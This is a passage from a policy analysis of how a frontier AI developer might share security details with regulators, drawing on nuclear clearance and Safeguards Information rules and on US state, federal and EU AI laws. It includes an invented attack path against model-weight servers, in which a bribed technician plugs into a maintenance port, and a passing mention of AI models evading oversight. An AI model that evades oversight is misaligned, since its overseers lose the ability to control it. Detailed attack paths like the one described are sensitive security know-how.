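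The government also checks a company for foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) before clearing it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)*, a company is under FOCI if a foreign interest has the power to direct the company's affairs in a way that could expose classified information or harm classified work. This power counts even if the foreign interest has not used it, or holds it through a contract instead of shares. Officials also weigh any record of espionage against American targets, the sensitivity of the information, and whether a foreign government owns part of the company.

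A company under FOCI cannot receive a clearance until it agrees on a remedy with the government and puts it in place. A company that already has a clearance can usually keep it during the negotiations if nothing suggests classified information is at risk. The main remedies for foreign ownership depend on how much power the investor has, and DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements* explains them with examples.

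| Foreign investor's position | Remedy | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Too few votes to choose a director, such as a British citizen with 10% | Board resolution | The board certifies that the investor will have no access to classified information and no post from which to influence classified work |
| A board seat without control, such as a Danish company with 25% | Security control agreement | At least one cleared US citizen joins the board as an outside director, and a committee of cleared directors oversees classified matters |
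| Effective control | Special security agreement | The investor keeps a minority voice on the board, but access to Top Secret and other especially sensitive material may require a national-interest finding |
| Effective control, with the investor giving up its votes | Proxy agreement or voting trust | Three cleared US citizens exercise the investor's votes, and the company faces no extra limits on access |

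Under a proxy agreement, the foreign owner can still refuse a merger, a bankruptcy filing or the sale of most of the company's assets, but it gives up control over nearly everything else. Under a voting trust, it also gives the trustees legal title to the company.

Suppose a Gulf state's investment fund owns 8% of the licensee and has no board seat. Foreign stakes of 5% or more can require a remedy, according to Corporate Compliance Insights' *Navigating Foreign Ownership Mitigation*. In this case a board resolution would probably be enough, but officials might ask for more if the fund had negotiated a veto over board decisions. A proxy board would be a serious option only if a foreign parent controlled the licensee.

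The fund's business dealings with the licensee could be harder to fix than its shareholding. If the fund also pays for a data centre that the licensee rents, it could pressure the licensee without casting a vote. The usual remedies include changing or ending such contracts and reducing foreign income. A developer short of computing power might value the data centre more than the clearance.

The rules also treat any person who is not a US citizen or national as a foreign interest, so a Canadian co-founder with a board seat could prompt a review even if every investor were American. Ordinary foreign researchers are unlikely to prompt one, because they don't direct the company.

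Suppose twenty of the sixty people who can read the licensee's weights are not citizens. The government can give these employees limited access to classified information only in rare cases, when a specific government contract urgently needs an unusual skill and no citizen with that skill is available. Even then, they can see nothing above Secret and no intelligence information. A foreign researcher who designs the defences around the weights might therefore not be allowed to read a classified report about who is trying to steal them.

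Some companies set up a subsidiary solely for US government business, as Cooley GO's *Facility Security Clearance Basics* notes. If the subsidiary does all the classified work, the government can exclude the parent from classified information instead of granting the parent a clearance. This works well when the subsidiary builds something for the Pentagon, but it would fail for the threat report. The parent owns the cards and employs the engineers who look after them, and the subsidiary could not tell those engineers about the report.

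### Why nuclear licensees can ask for themselves

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Facility Security Clearance and Safeguarding of National Security Information and Restricted Data* requires a licensee that needs to handle NRC classified information in connection with regulated activities to promptly request a facility clearance. The licensee does not need a sponsor or a government contract. If it has no existing clearance, it sends the NRC a plan of its security procedures, a floor plan and details of any foreign ownership. The NRC reviews these documents, conducts a security review and processes the licensee's key managers for clearance.

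The licensee must then report significant changes in foreign ownership or influence within 30 days. Every five years, it must either renew its security plan or certify that the plan is current. For Secret documents, the rules specify safeguards such as safes, locked steel cabinets and extra protection outside working hours. They also forbid employees to use birthdays as safe combinations.

A licensee that does not need to keep classified documents can avoid most of this. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Facility Security Clearance and Safeguarding of National Security Information and Restricted Data* distinguishes licensees that hold classified material from those that only read it at a government site or another cleared site. A small AI developer that expects two threat reports a year might prefer to send someone to read them.

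Individual clearances also follow from the licensed activity. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Access Authorization* sets two levels, L and Q. Both allow access to Secret material on a need-to-know basis, but only Q covers intelligence information, and Q requires a more thorough investigation. An AI regulator that copied this system would have to require the equivalent of Q for anyone who read threat reports.

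The applicant's fee is DCSA's charge for the investigation plus 90.2% of that charge for the NRC's processing. If the NRC accepts another agency's clearance, the fee is $95. A Q clearance normally needs renewal after five years and an L clearance after ten.

The applicant also fills in a long questionnaire about their private life. Foreign intelligence services would value the answers, as the 2015 breach of the government's personnel office showed. Clearing more of a developer's staff would therefore give officials more of this information to protect.

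In 2005 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission opened its clearance system to people who were neither licensees nor their contractors. It explained in *Broadening Scope of Access Authorization and Facility Security Clearance Regulations* (2005) that designers of advanced reactors might need classified information to plan safer designs and protective measures for operating plants. The manufacturer of the licensee's cards is in a similar position. It may be the only company that can repair the flaw, but a regulator that could clear only its own licensees could not show the manufacturer the report.

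The same change allowed groups opposing the proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain to seek clearances for the licensing hearing. Seven environmental and public-interest organisations had asked whether it would. Opposing groups would still have to show a need to know for each piece of information, and an NRC official or the presiding officer would decide whether they had.

The NRC does not pass Top Secret information to nuclear licensees, a limit that would matter a great deal for AI. Reports from an intercept or a source inside a foreign service may well be Top Secret, so an AI regulator with the same limit would still have to persuade the originating agency to produce a Secret version.

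### The Homeland Security programme

The Department of Homeland Security can clear private-sector staff without a procurement contract. In 2010, Executive Order 13549 set up a classified information programme, run by the department, for state, local, tribal and private-sector bodies. In 2015, Executive Order 13691 added a way to share classified cybersecurity information with companies that own or operate critical infrastructure, such as banks and power plants.

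Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *DHS CCIPP*, the department does much of the work that a company's own security officer would otherwise do. This makes the programme less demanding for the company than an ordinary facility clearance, but it is open only to companies that do not need to store classified material, have no other classified contracts and do not already have a facility clearance. An AI developer doing classified work for the Pentagon would therefore be ineligible, though it could use its clearance from that work.

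A developer with no such work would first need to qualify as critical infrastructure, which is uncertain because AI is not yet a sector of its own. If it qualified, its security chief could hear about the flaw in the cards. The programme covers cybersecurity information, so it might not cover the approach to the cooling contractor.

A company with foreign investment can still be cleared. The department can propose a remedy to the other four bodies that run clearance systems, and if one objects, the department can ask the president's national security adviser to decide. But the information must be releasable to the investor's country, which could defeat the purpose if that country's government were the suspect.

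Extending the department's programme would be quicker than copying the NRC's system, because the programme already exists and doesn't require a company to have a safe for classified documents. But the NRC's system gives a licensee more, because it lets the company keep documents and makes access to intelligence part of a continuing relationship with the regulator that judges its defences.

### Hiring people who know the threat

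AI companies are also recruiting people with intelligence experience. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) uses Revelio Labs data compiled by Reuters to report that Anthropic had hired 33 people for counterintelligence jobs in 2026 by mid-November, up from 14 in 2025. OpenAI hired 22, up from nine, and Nvidia hired 16. Most such jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000. The figures count people by their new job, so some may never have worked for an intelligence agency.

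Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* that the Financial Times found OpenAI had hired from the CIA and Anthropic had recruited from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs monitoring its own staff. OpenAI's head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and a former director of the NSA sits on its board. Anthropic's national security advisory council includes a former deputy director of the CIA.

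A former intelligence officer could help the licensee even without access to classified information. She would know how a foreign intelligence service approaches a technician, and might recognise the signs before any agency did. She could also help catch applicants with false identities. Anthropic says in a filing before its stock-market listing that it has already faced this threat. If the company accepted the vetting help offered in NSPM-11, she would know what to ask for.

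Without a sponsor and a current need to know, a manager who used to read classified reports is limited to the tearline like everyone else, although she may be better at interpreting it. A recent clearance should save time if the company later seeks access. According to Jones, a manager who has been without one for more than 24 months must start again with a new questionnaire.

She may also find that her employer ignores her. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, told Fortune that by the time security staff raise concerns about a relationship, the executive may be unwilling to listen. Officials would have more leverage over a company with a facility clearance, because the company can keep its clearance only if its senior manager keeps a personal one.

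These hires could also weaken the regulator. An official who hopes for a $500,000 job may hesitate to criticise a likely employer's defences. Officials may also warn a former colleague at one developer before they warn its competitors, which may be a crime if the warning is classified. Banning officials from joining a licensee for a year or two after they leave the regulator would reduce the temptation, but it would make the regulator's jobs less attractive. Christopher Falkenberg, a former Secret Service agent who now runs a security firm, says there are already too few experienced people to meet demand, and a new regulator would have to recruit from the same small group on government pay.

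## What developers already tell regulators about their security

A security licence would also require the licensee to describe its own defences to the regulator, including weaknesses such as old remote-management cards. No US law yet requires AI developers to file a full security plan, but California requires the largest developers to publish an outline of how they protect their model weights. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that give it incomplete answers about security.

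### California's published frameworks

Most of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to "large frontier developers", which train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have revenues above $500 million a year. Each must publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it manages catastrophic risks. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer stops insiders and outsiders from altering or transferring unreleased model weights.

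An analysis by the California State Assembly noted that developers only have to explain whether and how they assess and manage these risks. The law sets no minimum for that explanation, so a paragraph on weight security might be enough.

Developers also have a reason to keep the paragraph vague. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about following it. If the licensee's framework promised to replace the old cards by April, the licensee would be in breach in May, whereas a breach of a promise to provide "appropriate protections for hardware" would be hard to prove.

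A developer may redact whatever it must to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret. It must also keep the unredacted text for five years, but it does not have to send it to the state. The Attorney General could probably demand that text in an investigation, which may be why developers have to keep it. But a careful developer would leave its network design out of the framework from the start, so even the unredacted version would not contain it.

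Large developers send one regular confidential filing to California's Office of Emergency Services. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they summarise any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. The summaries and reports of safety incidents are exempt from the state's public records act. The summaries mostly concern what a model might do inside the company, such as evading oversight, so they would probably not mention the cards.

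The Attorney General might learn more about the cards from an employee. A developer must not stop staff who manage the risk of critical safety incidents from telling the Attorney General or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger to the public, or about a violation of the law. If the licensee's head of data-centre security believed that the company was ignoring its own framework, she could explain how, and the company would have no chance to redact her report. The report would also be exempt from the records act, but the Attorney General could still pass it to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or another state agency, after "strongly" considering the risks to the developer's cybersecurity and to national security.

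### New York's registration and Illinois's audits

New York nearly required developers to give state officials their full safety and security protocols. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a duty to make unredacted protocols available to the state's homeland security division and its Attorney General. The Governor negotiated changes with lawmakers and signed the amended law in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

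The New York State Legislature's amended text, *A. 9449*, does not contain that duty. A large developer must instead publish a framework that describes "in detail" how it handles the same ten topics as in California. The wording sets a higher standard than California's, but a developer may redact the detail for the same reasons in both states.

New York will also require something like a licence. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the costs of a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The statement gives the company's names and addresses, its main owners and three people for officials to contact. The developer must renew it every two years, or sooner if the details change. The statement does not have to describe the company's defences, although the list of owners would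 help an official worried about foreign investors.

The new office has the power to consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks, and it could presumably ask for unredacted copies. But the exemption from the state's records law covers incident reports and assessments of internal-use risk, and does not mention frameworks. To promise secrecy for an unredacted framework, the office would have to rely on the law's general exceptions.

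The exemption for internal-use assessments has a drafting problem. It refers to assessments under section 1421, but the duty to send them is in section 1422. The matching reference is correct in California's law, on which much of the text is based. A court would probably accept what the legislators meant, but a developer with a sensitive filing might not want to rely on that.

Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring developers to hire an independent auditor each year. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The duties to hire an auditor and publish a framework begin in 2028.

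Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may forbid notes or copies. The auditor then writes a report on whether the developer has substantially complied, where it has departed from the requirements, and how well its internal controls work.

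The state receives much less than the auditor does. Within 30 days the developer must publish the report with redactions and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. If the officials ask to see the report, they are still entitled only to a redacted version. The developer therefore decides first what the state may read about its failings, although it may redact only what is necessary.

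The Act's unusually broad records exemptions cover unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers that the state obtains, even though the audit provisions give officials no right to demand either. Legislators may have expected the state to get these documents another way, such as through a lawsuit.

The audit might also miss the cards, because the auditor checks whether the developer has published a framework and followed it, not whether its defences would stop a foreign intelligence service. The auditor must have access to technical experts in frontier model safety, but someone who can test a model for dangerous behaviour may know nothing about server-management hardware.

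### Questions from Brussels

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable general-purpose models. Article 55 requires them to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for both the model and its physical infrastructure, but does not define "adequate". Physical infrastructure matters to the licensee because someone with physical access, such as a cooling technician, could threaten the weights without logging in.

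The Commission's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply. Its safety and security chapter is for developers of the most advanced models. The news site Arab 48 reported in October 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral were among the signatories.

The November 2024 draft of the Code called for two documents, according to The Decoder's *EU AI office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft*: a general framework covering measures such as access control and the protection of weights, and a separate report on each model assessing how well the measures worked. The final Code kept both. Signatories must also state which kinds of attacker their defences should stop, so each developer in effect writes its own design basis threat. They give the Commission's AI Office the unredacted framework and may publish a summary. The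 AI Office can therefore read passages that California officials would normally see only as a note about a redaction.

Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission require a developer to produce its compliance documents and any additional information needed to show that it meets its duties. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and warn of possible fines, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model.

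The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 29 August 2026, less than a month after its enforcement powers began. One set asked developers about security against physical, human and AI-related risks, outside evaluations, and how they monitor models after release. Another set went to more than 30 companies and concerned copyright and training data. Mondaq reports the two sets separately and does not say how many developers received the security questions. Some press reports merge them, which gives the impression that 30 companies were asked about their security.

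The European Commission has requested information from companies including OpenAI and Anthropic, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. Arab 48 reported that the Commission was reviewing companies' replies by 11 October. The requests do not mean the Commission has found that anyone broke the law. Companies with inadequate safeguards can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

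Under Article 78, officials and others who apply the Act must keep developers' trade secrets and other confidential information confidential. They may ask only for data that is strictly necessary, must protect it with adequate cybersecurity, and must delete it once they no longer need it. The duty to delete is especially useful for a security plan, because it goes out of date slowly. However, the article does not require clearances for the officials who read developers' replies or specify how they must store printed copies.

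The AI Act does not give the AI Office an intelligence service to advise it on what to ask developers. A developer might answer a request about "physical and human risks" with ten pages on badges and background checks and nothing about the management cards.

American developers face a further difficulty because their replies go to a foreign authority. Suppose a US agency gives a licensee a classified warning, and the licensee responds by moving its cards to a separate network. The licensee can probably tell Brussels about the move, but explaining the reason could disclose the warning.

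### What Congress has proposed

The closest thing to a federal security filing is a bill, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act (S. 5601), which Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced on 29 September 2026. According to The Vanguard USA (2026), it would apply to companies that have or are seeking Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total. To be covered, a company would also need to have spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years, or to use a model from a company that had.

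These suppliers would report how they vet staff, deal with insider threats, control access, secure their supply chains and protect their weights from theft and tampering. They would submit the information with any bid and recertify it at least every 90 days. Each recertification would let the Pentagon check whether the licensee still planned to replace the cards in spring. However, suppliers could end up filing nearly the same sensitive document four times a year.

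A supplier that builds on another company's model would have trouble reporting some of this. It can describe its own staff and servers, but it may know no more than the public about how the original developer protects the weights. Either the Pentagon's rules would have to require the developer to report directly, or the supplier would have to ask the developer for a document that the developer had good reason to withhold.

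The Vanguard USA's account of S. 5601 mentions no special protection for the reports. Without it, the Pentagon would have to rely on general law. The Trade Secrets Act would restrict officials from disclosing trade secrets, and the department could probably handle the reports as controlled unclassified information (CUI). Procurement law also shields some bids from public release, but a recertification filed ninety days after the contract is signed may not count as part of a bid. Writing protection into the bill would be safer for a filing about weaknesses in the security of model weights.

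A narrower proposal, an amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June, also uses the term "covered artificial intelligence contractors" for the companies it covers. It would have the Secretary of Defense give them voluntary guidance on insider threats and espionage, and assess those risks within a year. The passage on guidance does not call for the companies to report anything.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 18 September. It would require developers to let the NSA evaluate powerful models before release to check whether they could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, according to Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*. The NSA would learn a great deal about what the licensee's model can do, but it might learn nothing about who can enter the server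 hall.

An export licence application might have been a more useful filing. Mills reports that during the June dispute over Mythos and Fable, the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to transfer the models, even to foreign nationals it employed in the United States. A company applying to share controlled technology with a foreign employee normally explains how it will limit what that person can access, and export law restricts disclosure of the application. Anthropic withdrew both models instead, so it may never have filed an application.

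Senators Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim, all Democrats, have introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* (2026). It is unclear what, if anything, the bill would require developers to file about their own defences, or how officials would protect those filings. Warner may become chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee in January, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). That would put him in a good position to ask what the agencies tell developers in return.

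Anthropic has drafted its own bill and shared it privately with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that, under the bill, developers would publish safety plans, and outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each company and its models. The evaluators would have 72 hours to report certain imminent risks to the department. Registration would give the government some control over who sees a developer's secrets, which Illinois's law does not clearly provide. The draft's confidentiality terms are not public.

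Anthropic's bill would also override some state laws on risk disclosure and outside evaluation, so Illinois could lose its audits before the first one takes place. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were discussing a separate bill that would override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models. The negotiators had not yet published any text. According to Crowell & Moring, the FRONTIER Act, which has 11 co-sponsors from both parties, also includes independent audits.

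As of December 2026, Congress does not appear to have passed any of these proposals. Bills still pending when the new Congress begins in January will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce them.

### The same paragraph in three documents

Network segmentation means dividing a network so that an intruder in one part cannot easily reach the others. The passages below are invented, but they show how the licensee might describe its segmentation to different readers. Its public framework might contain this:

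> We keep unreleased model weights on networks separate from our office systems. Staff need approval and a hardware security key to cross between them, and we monitor every connection. We have removed details of our network design to protect our cybersecurity.

The licensee might tell a regulator more in a confidential filing, such as a reply to the European Commission or a report under S. 5601:

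> We hold weights in a restricted zone at each of our three data centres. About sixty employees can enter the zones, through gateway servers that record their sessions. The cards that manage our servers have their own network at two sites but share one with building systems at the third. We will separate the two networks by the end of April and have increased monitoring in the meantime.

The full security plan would name the site and explain the problem:

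> At Site C, 212 older management cards share a network with the cooling controllers because the contractor's software needs both. A laptop plugged into any of nine maintenance ports in the server hall can reach the cards without passing through a gateway. An alert should follow within a minute, but from midnight to 6 a.m. one engineer covers all three sites. In the last two drills, she took 19 and 34 minutes to respond. New cards arrive on 18 April.

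The public version is accurate but almost useless to a regulator, and an attacker learns little from it either. The company correctly states that its office systems are separate from the weights, but it never mentions the cooling system.

The confidential filing gives the regulator enough detail to ask a follow-up question but not enough to judge the defences. "Increased monitoring" might mean a guard beside every maintenance port, or an alert that nobody reads until morning. Even so, a leak could do considerable harm, because an attacker would learn that one of the three sites has a weakness and roughly when the licensee will fix it.

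Only the plan lets the regulator connect the licensee's defences with the intelligence. An official who knows that a foreign service attacks this model of card from a maintenance laptop would see the danger and could ask the licensee to lock the nine ports the same day. But a spy who obtained the plan would also know which ports to use and when to try them.

The regulator may not need to keep all of this. It could review the drill times during an inspection and record only whether they were acceptable. But someone outside the company has to see them, and under current state laws that would most likely be an Illinois auditor in 2028.

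### How the regimes compare

The table runs roughly from the most security detail that government could receive to the least.

| Regime | Status in December 2026 | Security detail that reaches government | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 91 request | In use since August | Whatever the Commission specifies and needs, possibly including network design | Strong: Article 78 requires confidentiality, secure handling and deletion |
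| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, in use | Unredacted framework and a report on each model | Strong: Article 78 |
| S. 5601 | Bill in committee | Vetting, insider-threat, access-control, supply-chain and weight-protection measures, recertified every 90 days | Uncertain: no special protection reported, so probably general federal law |
| Illinois SB 315 | In force from January 2027, audits from 2028 | Redacted audit report, though the auditor sees the full material | Strong against records requests, including for any unredacted report the state obtains |
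| Anthropic's draft bill | Private draft | Published safety plan and evaluators' warnings of imminent risks | Not public |
| New York RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Published framework, "in detail" but with redactions | Moderate: redaction protects the framework, but the records exemption does not mention unredacted copies |
| California SB 53 | In force | Published framework in outline, with redactions | Moderate: redaction protects the framework, and a records exemption covers other filings |
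| American AI Security Act | Pending bill | Access to the model, with little sign of any filing about defences | Unclear |
| Warner, Schatz and Kim bill | Pending bill | Unclear | Unclear |

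## Safeguards Information, the nuclear category for security plans

Few companies would volunteer details like Site C's nine maintenance ports and single overnight engineer unless they trusted everyone who might read them. Nuclear plants have to give the NRC documents containing this kind of detail, and Congress created a category for them called Safeguards Information (SGI). SGI is unclassified, but anyone who leaks it, including the company that wrote it, can face penalties.

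### The gap that Congress filled in 1980

If a nuclear plant's guard roster shows that a patrol leaves the cooling-water intake at 2:10 a.m. and comes back at 2:50, a saboteur who reads it will know when to arrive and how long he has. But the roster is not a state secret. A private company writes it and every guard has to read it, so treating it like an intelligence report would mean getting security clearances for the whole guard force.

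The NRC could not order everyone to lock up security plans on its own authority, because Title 42 of the U.S. Code (*The Public Health and Welfare*) lets it restrict information only where a law grants it that power. The Trade Secrets Act would not stop a fencing contractor, for example, from leaving a copy unsecured.

Section 147 of the Atomic Energy Act, which became law on 30 June 1980, gave the NRC the power it needed to restrict disclosure of security information. The section covers a licensee's or applicant's detailed measures for guarding nuclear material, its procedures for tracking plutonium and enriched uranium, and the location of certain equipment vital to a plant's safety. It applies only to details that identify a particular company's arrangements, so it doesn't restrict a general textbook on physical security.

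Before the NRC restricts information, Congress requires it to find that disclosure could reasonably be expected to do significant harm by making theft, diversion or sabotage significantly more likely. The NRC must then apply the minimum restrictions needed. A plant could not use SGI to withhold a letter about late paperwork just because the letter was embarrassing.

With each new rule or order, the NRC must send Congress a report that names the type of information, explains the expected harm and justifies the restriction as the minimum needed. It also had to report quarterly on its use of the power until May 2000, when that duty ended under a later law on reports to Congress. The NRC can't use section 147 to keep SGI from the authorised committees of Congress. Courts can review its decision that the section applies to a document, as they review other refusals under FOIA. Section 147 is a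 withholding statute, so it triggers FOIA's Exemption 3.

Congress also does not let the NRC withhold the routes and quantities of nuclear shipments from the public. However, the NRC protects the schedules and itineraries of particular shipments until ten days after the last shipment in a series. People can therefore learn that spent fuel passes through their town, but not when the next shipment will come.

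### What a plant does with a protected document

Most of the present rules date from the NRC's *Protection of Safeguards Information* (2008), which changed which people, information and materials the category covers. The eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, sets out the general duty in *§ 73.21 Protection of Safeguards Information*. Every licensee, applicant or "other person who produces, receives, or acquires" SGI must protect it from unauthorised disclosure. This includes the fencing contractor and a lawyer who reads the security plan for a group that opposes the plant.

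The eCFR's *§ 73.22 Protection of Safeguards Information* sets out what information a power plant must protect and how. This information includes the overall security plan, alarm layouts, patrol routes, lock combinations, and the size, weapons and arrival times of response forces. It also includes the parts of an inspection report that reveal weaknesses the plant has not yet fixed.

Suppose a plant moves two motion detectors and its security manager redraws the alarm layout. Someone authorised to designate SGI, who may be a plant employee, marks the top and bottom of every page. The first page also carries that person's name, title and organisation, the date of the decision, and a warning about civil and criminal penalties. The plant can do this without waiting for a government official to approve the marking, which it would have to do if the layout were classified.

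The manager may show the layout only to people who need to know what is in it. They must also have passed a fingerprint-based FBI criminal-records check and a background check that finds them trustworthy and reliable. The NRC exempts some people from the checks because of their occupation. Nobody needs a security clearance to see the layout, and the access rule does not require US citizenship.

When no authorised person is watching the layout, it must be kept in a locked security container with nothing on the outside to indicate its contents. The manager may make the copies the work requires without asking whoever designated the layout as Safeguards Information, but someone must first check that the copier does not keep an image in its memory or send one over a network.

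Anyone mailing Safeguards Information must seal it in two envelopes, with the inner one marked "Safeguards Information" and no sign of the contents on the outer one. The sender can use first-class mail or a delivery company that tracks its parcels. Email must be encrypted with a method that the NRC has approved. The NRC relaxes the transmission rules in emergencies, so a plant under attack can call for help on any telephone.

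The computer rules are the strictest and the most dated. The manager has to draw the layout on a stand-alone computer, one not connected to any network that unauthorised people can use. Unless the computer is kept in an approved security container, its operating system must be on a removable disk that goes into a locked container after work.

Once the layout no longer meets the legal test, the marking must come off. The plant can decide this alone only if it made the original designation. Otherwise it must get the NRC's approval or consult whoever made the designation. Staff may burn or shred copies they no longer need. Under the eCFR, pieces up to a quarter inch wide are acceptable if several documents are thoroughly mixed.

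Anyone who breaks these rules can face civil fines, whether or not they hold a licence. Section 147 also brings the rules under the Atomic Energy Act's criminal provisions, so a wilful leak can be a crime. A manager who sells the layout therefore faces much the same legal risk as an official who sells the NRC's copy.

Research reactors with less dangerous material may protect Safeguards Information under lighter rules called modified handling. The eCFR's *§ 73.23 Protection of Safeguards Information—Modified Handling* allows a locked drawer instead of a security container. Staff may work on the facility's ordinary computers if they protect the files with a password or encryption, and they may send encrypted files over a network. Readers must pass the same checks, which makes sense because a disloyal employee can copy a document as easily at a university as at a power station.

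### Planning against an attacker on paper

Safeguards Information (SGI) protects information sent in both directions. A plant sends its security plan to the NRC, and the NRC sends the plant details of the design basis threat, the attacker that the plan must defeat. The public rules describe this attacker in general terms. The details are in an "adversary characteristics document", which the eCFR lists as SGI alongside the plant's own plan.

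A plant's operators start by working out what an attacker would have to destroy. According to the NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposed overhaul of the security rules, they build their defences around "target sets", which are combinations of equipment and operator actions. In a simplified plant with two cooling pumps and an emergency supply, an attacker would have to wreck all three to succeed, so together they form a target set.

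The operator then works out which target sets the official attacker could destroy, given the people and equipment described on paper. It must consider cyberattacks as well as bombs. It arranges barriers, detectors and guards so that the guards can stop the attacker before he destroys a target set. Current rules require at least ten armed responders, four tactical drills a year, and yearly exercises in which mock attackers test the guards.

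None of this requires the operator to hold raw intelligence. A guard captain needs to know how many people might attack the site and what they might carry, but not who told the government. Officials can read the classified reports, decide what they imply, and write a description of the threat that uncleared people can use for years.

An AI regulator could do the same. Its description might read, in part:

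> The attacker has one engineer's password and the help of one contractor who can enter a server hall. He also knows of an unpublished flaw in one common type of server hardware, and he can wait two years.

The licensee could test its plan against this attacker room by room. At Site C, a bribed technician with a laptop could plug into a maintenance port, use the flaw to take over a management card, and have at least 19 minutes before anyone came. The licensee would not have to know about the intercept to discover that it needed to lock the ports. It would still want the tearline, because it could not learn from a general description that a foreign service had just approached its own cooling contractor.

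The nuclear precedent is less useful for describing the attacker. The NRC says its design basis threat focuses on non-state actors. A regulator worried about model weights would have to describe a foreign intelligence service, whose methods are harder to learn and change more often than those of a group with a truck bomb. Some of that description would probably have to be classified, so engineers without clearances could not use that part.

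### Outsiders who want to read the plan

Opponents of a nuclear plant can challenge it in a licensing hearing, and some may want to argue that its security is too weak. It is hard for them to do so without reading the security plan. If only the plant's operator holds the plan, the operator decides whether they have a need to know what is in it. If NRC staff also have a copy, as they would with a plan submitted for a licence, the staff decide. The presiding officer settles any dispute.

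An opponent who gets past this stage must pass the same checks as an employee, unless exempt, and then has the same duties. If her expert concluded that the guards would arrive too late, she could argue the point in a closed session but could not tell the people who live next to the plant. This lets someone other than the regulator test the plan, but the public cannot check the outcome.

Opponents will soon have less time under new hearing rules that the NRC published on 3 November, which the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) describes. The rules apply to cases the NRC announces from 3 December. The NRC expects to finish most cases within about 11 to 13.5 months and the simplest in under six. It has also abolished the file of documents that its staff used to compile for hearings and narrowed what other participants must disclose.

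The changes that National Law Review describes do not alter the need-to-know test, but background checks and disputes over who may read what take time. Opponents must also now state whether they object to something inadequate in an application or to something missing from it. They may have to make that choice about a security plan before they have seen it. However, the NRC dropped a proposal to limit representation by non-lawyers, which will help local groups that rely on a retired engineer.

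### The 2026 proposal to put SGI on networks

The hearing rules are part of a wider overhaul that President Trump ordered in May 2025. The NRC published its security proposal on 26 June 2026 and took comments until 27 July. As of September, it planned to issue the final rule on 12 January 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026).

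The proposal would relax the stand-alone computer rule. Authorised people could view SGI on networked computers through a virtual desktop, which shows a document on the screen while the file stays on a central server. The server would have to meet the federal standard for CUI on company systems. Staff could also discuss SGI over commercial encrypted phone services without asking the NRC to approve the encryption. Draft guidance would cover precautions such as switching off recording and transcription.

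The NRC argues that stand-alone machines are a heavy burden, especially for companies designing new reactors with security built in, and that cybersecurity has improved since it wrote the rules. It also argues that it has been treating unclassified information too much like classified information, given that the design basis threat is about non-state attackers. But a thief who broke into a shared server might take the plans of several plants at once, whereas a thief now has to reach a particular safe or machine.

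Most of the controversy concerns guards rather than documents. The proposal would remove the minimum of ten armed responders and cut tactical drills from four a year to two. Each member of a shift would take part in a full mock attack once every three years instead of annually. NRC chairman Ho Nieh said the changes would cut unnecessary burden "without compromising security". The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) argues that the aim is simply to save reactor owners money.

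The NRC estimates that the owners would receive nearly all the savings, between $557 million and about $1 billion over thirty years. An AI regulator should therefore be careful about which version of the nuclear rules it copies. The savings do not prove that security would suffer, but nobody yet knows how well the new version works.

### An AI version, clause by clause

The illustrative clauses below adapt section 147 and its rules for a frontier AI licence. No bill contains them. They use the name Model Security Information for the category.

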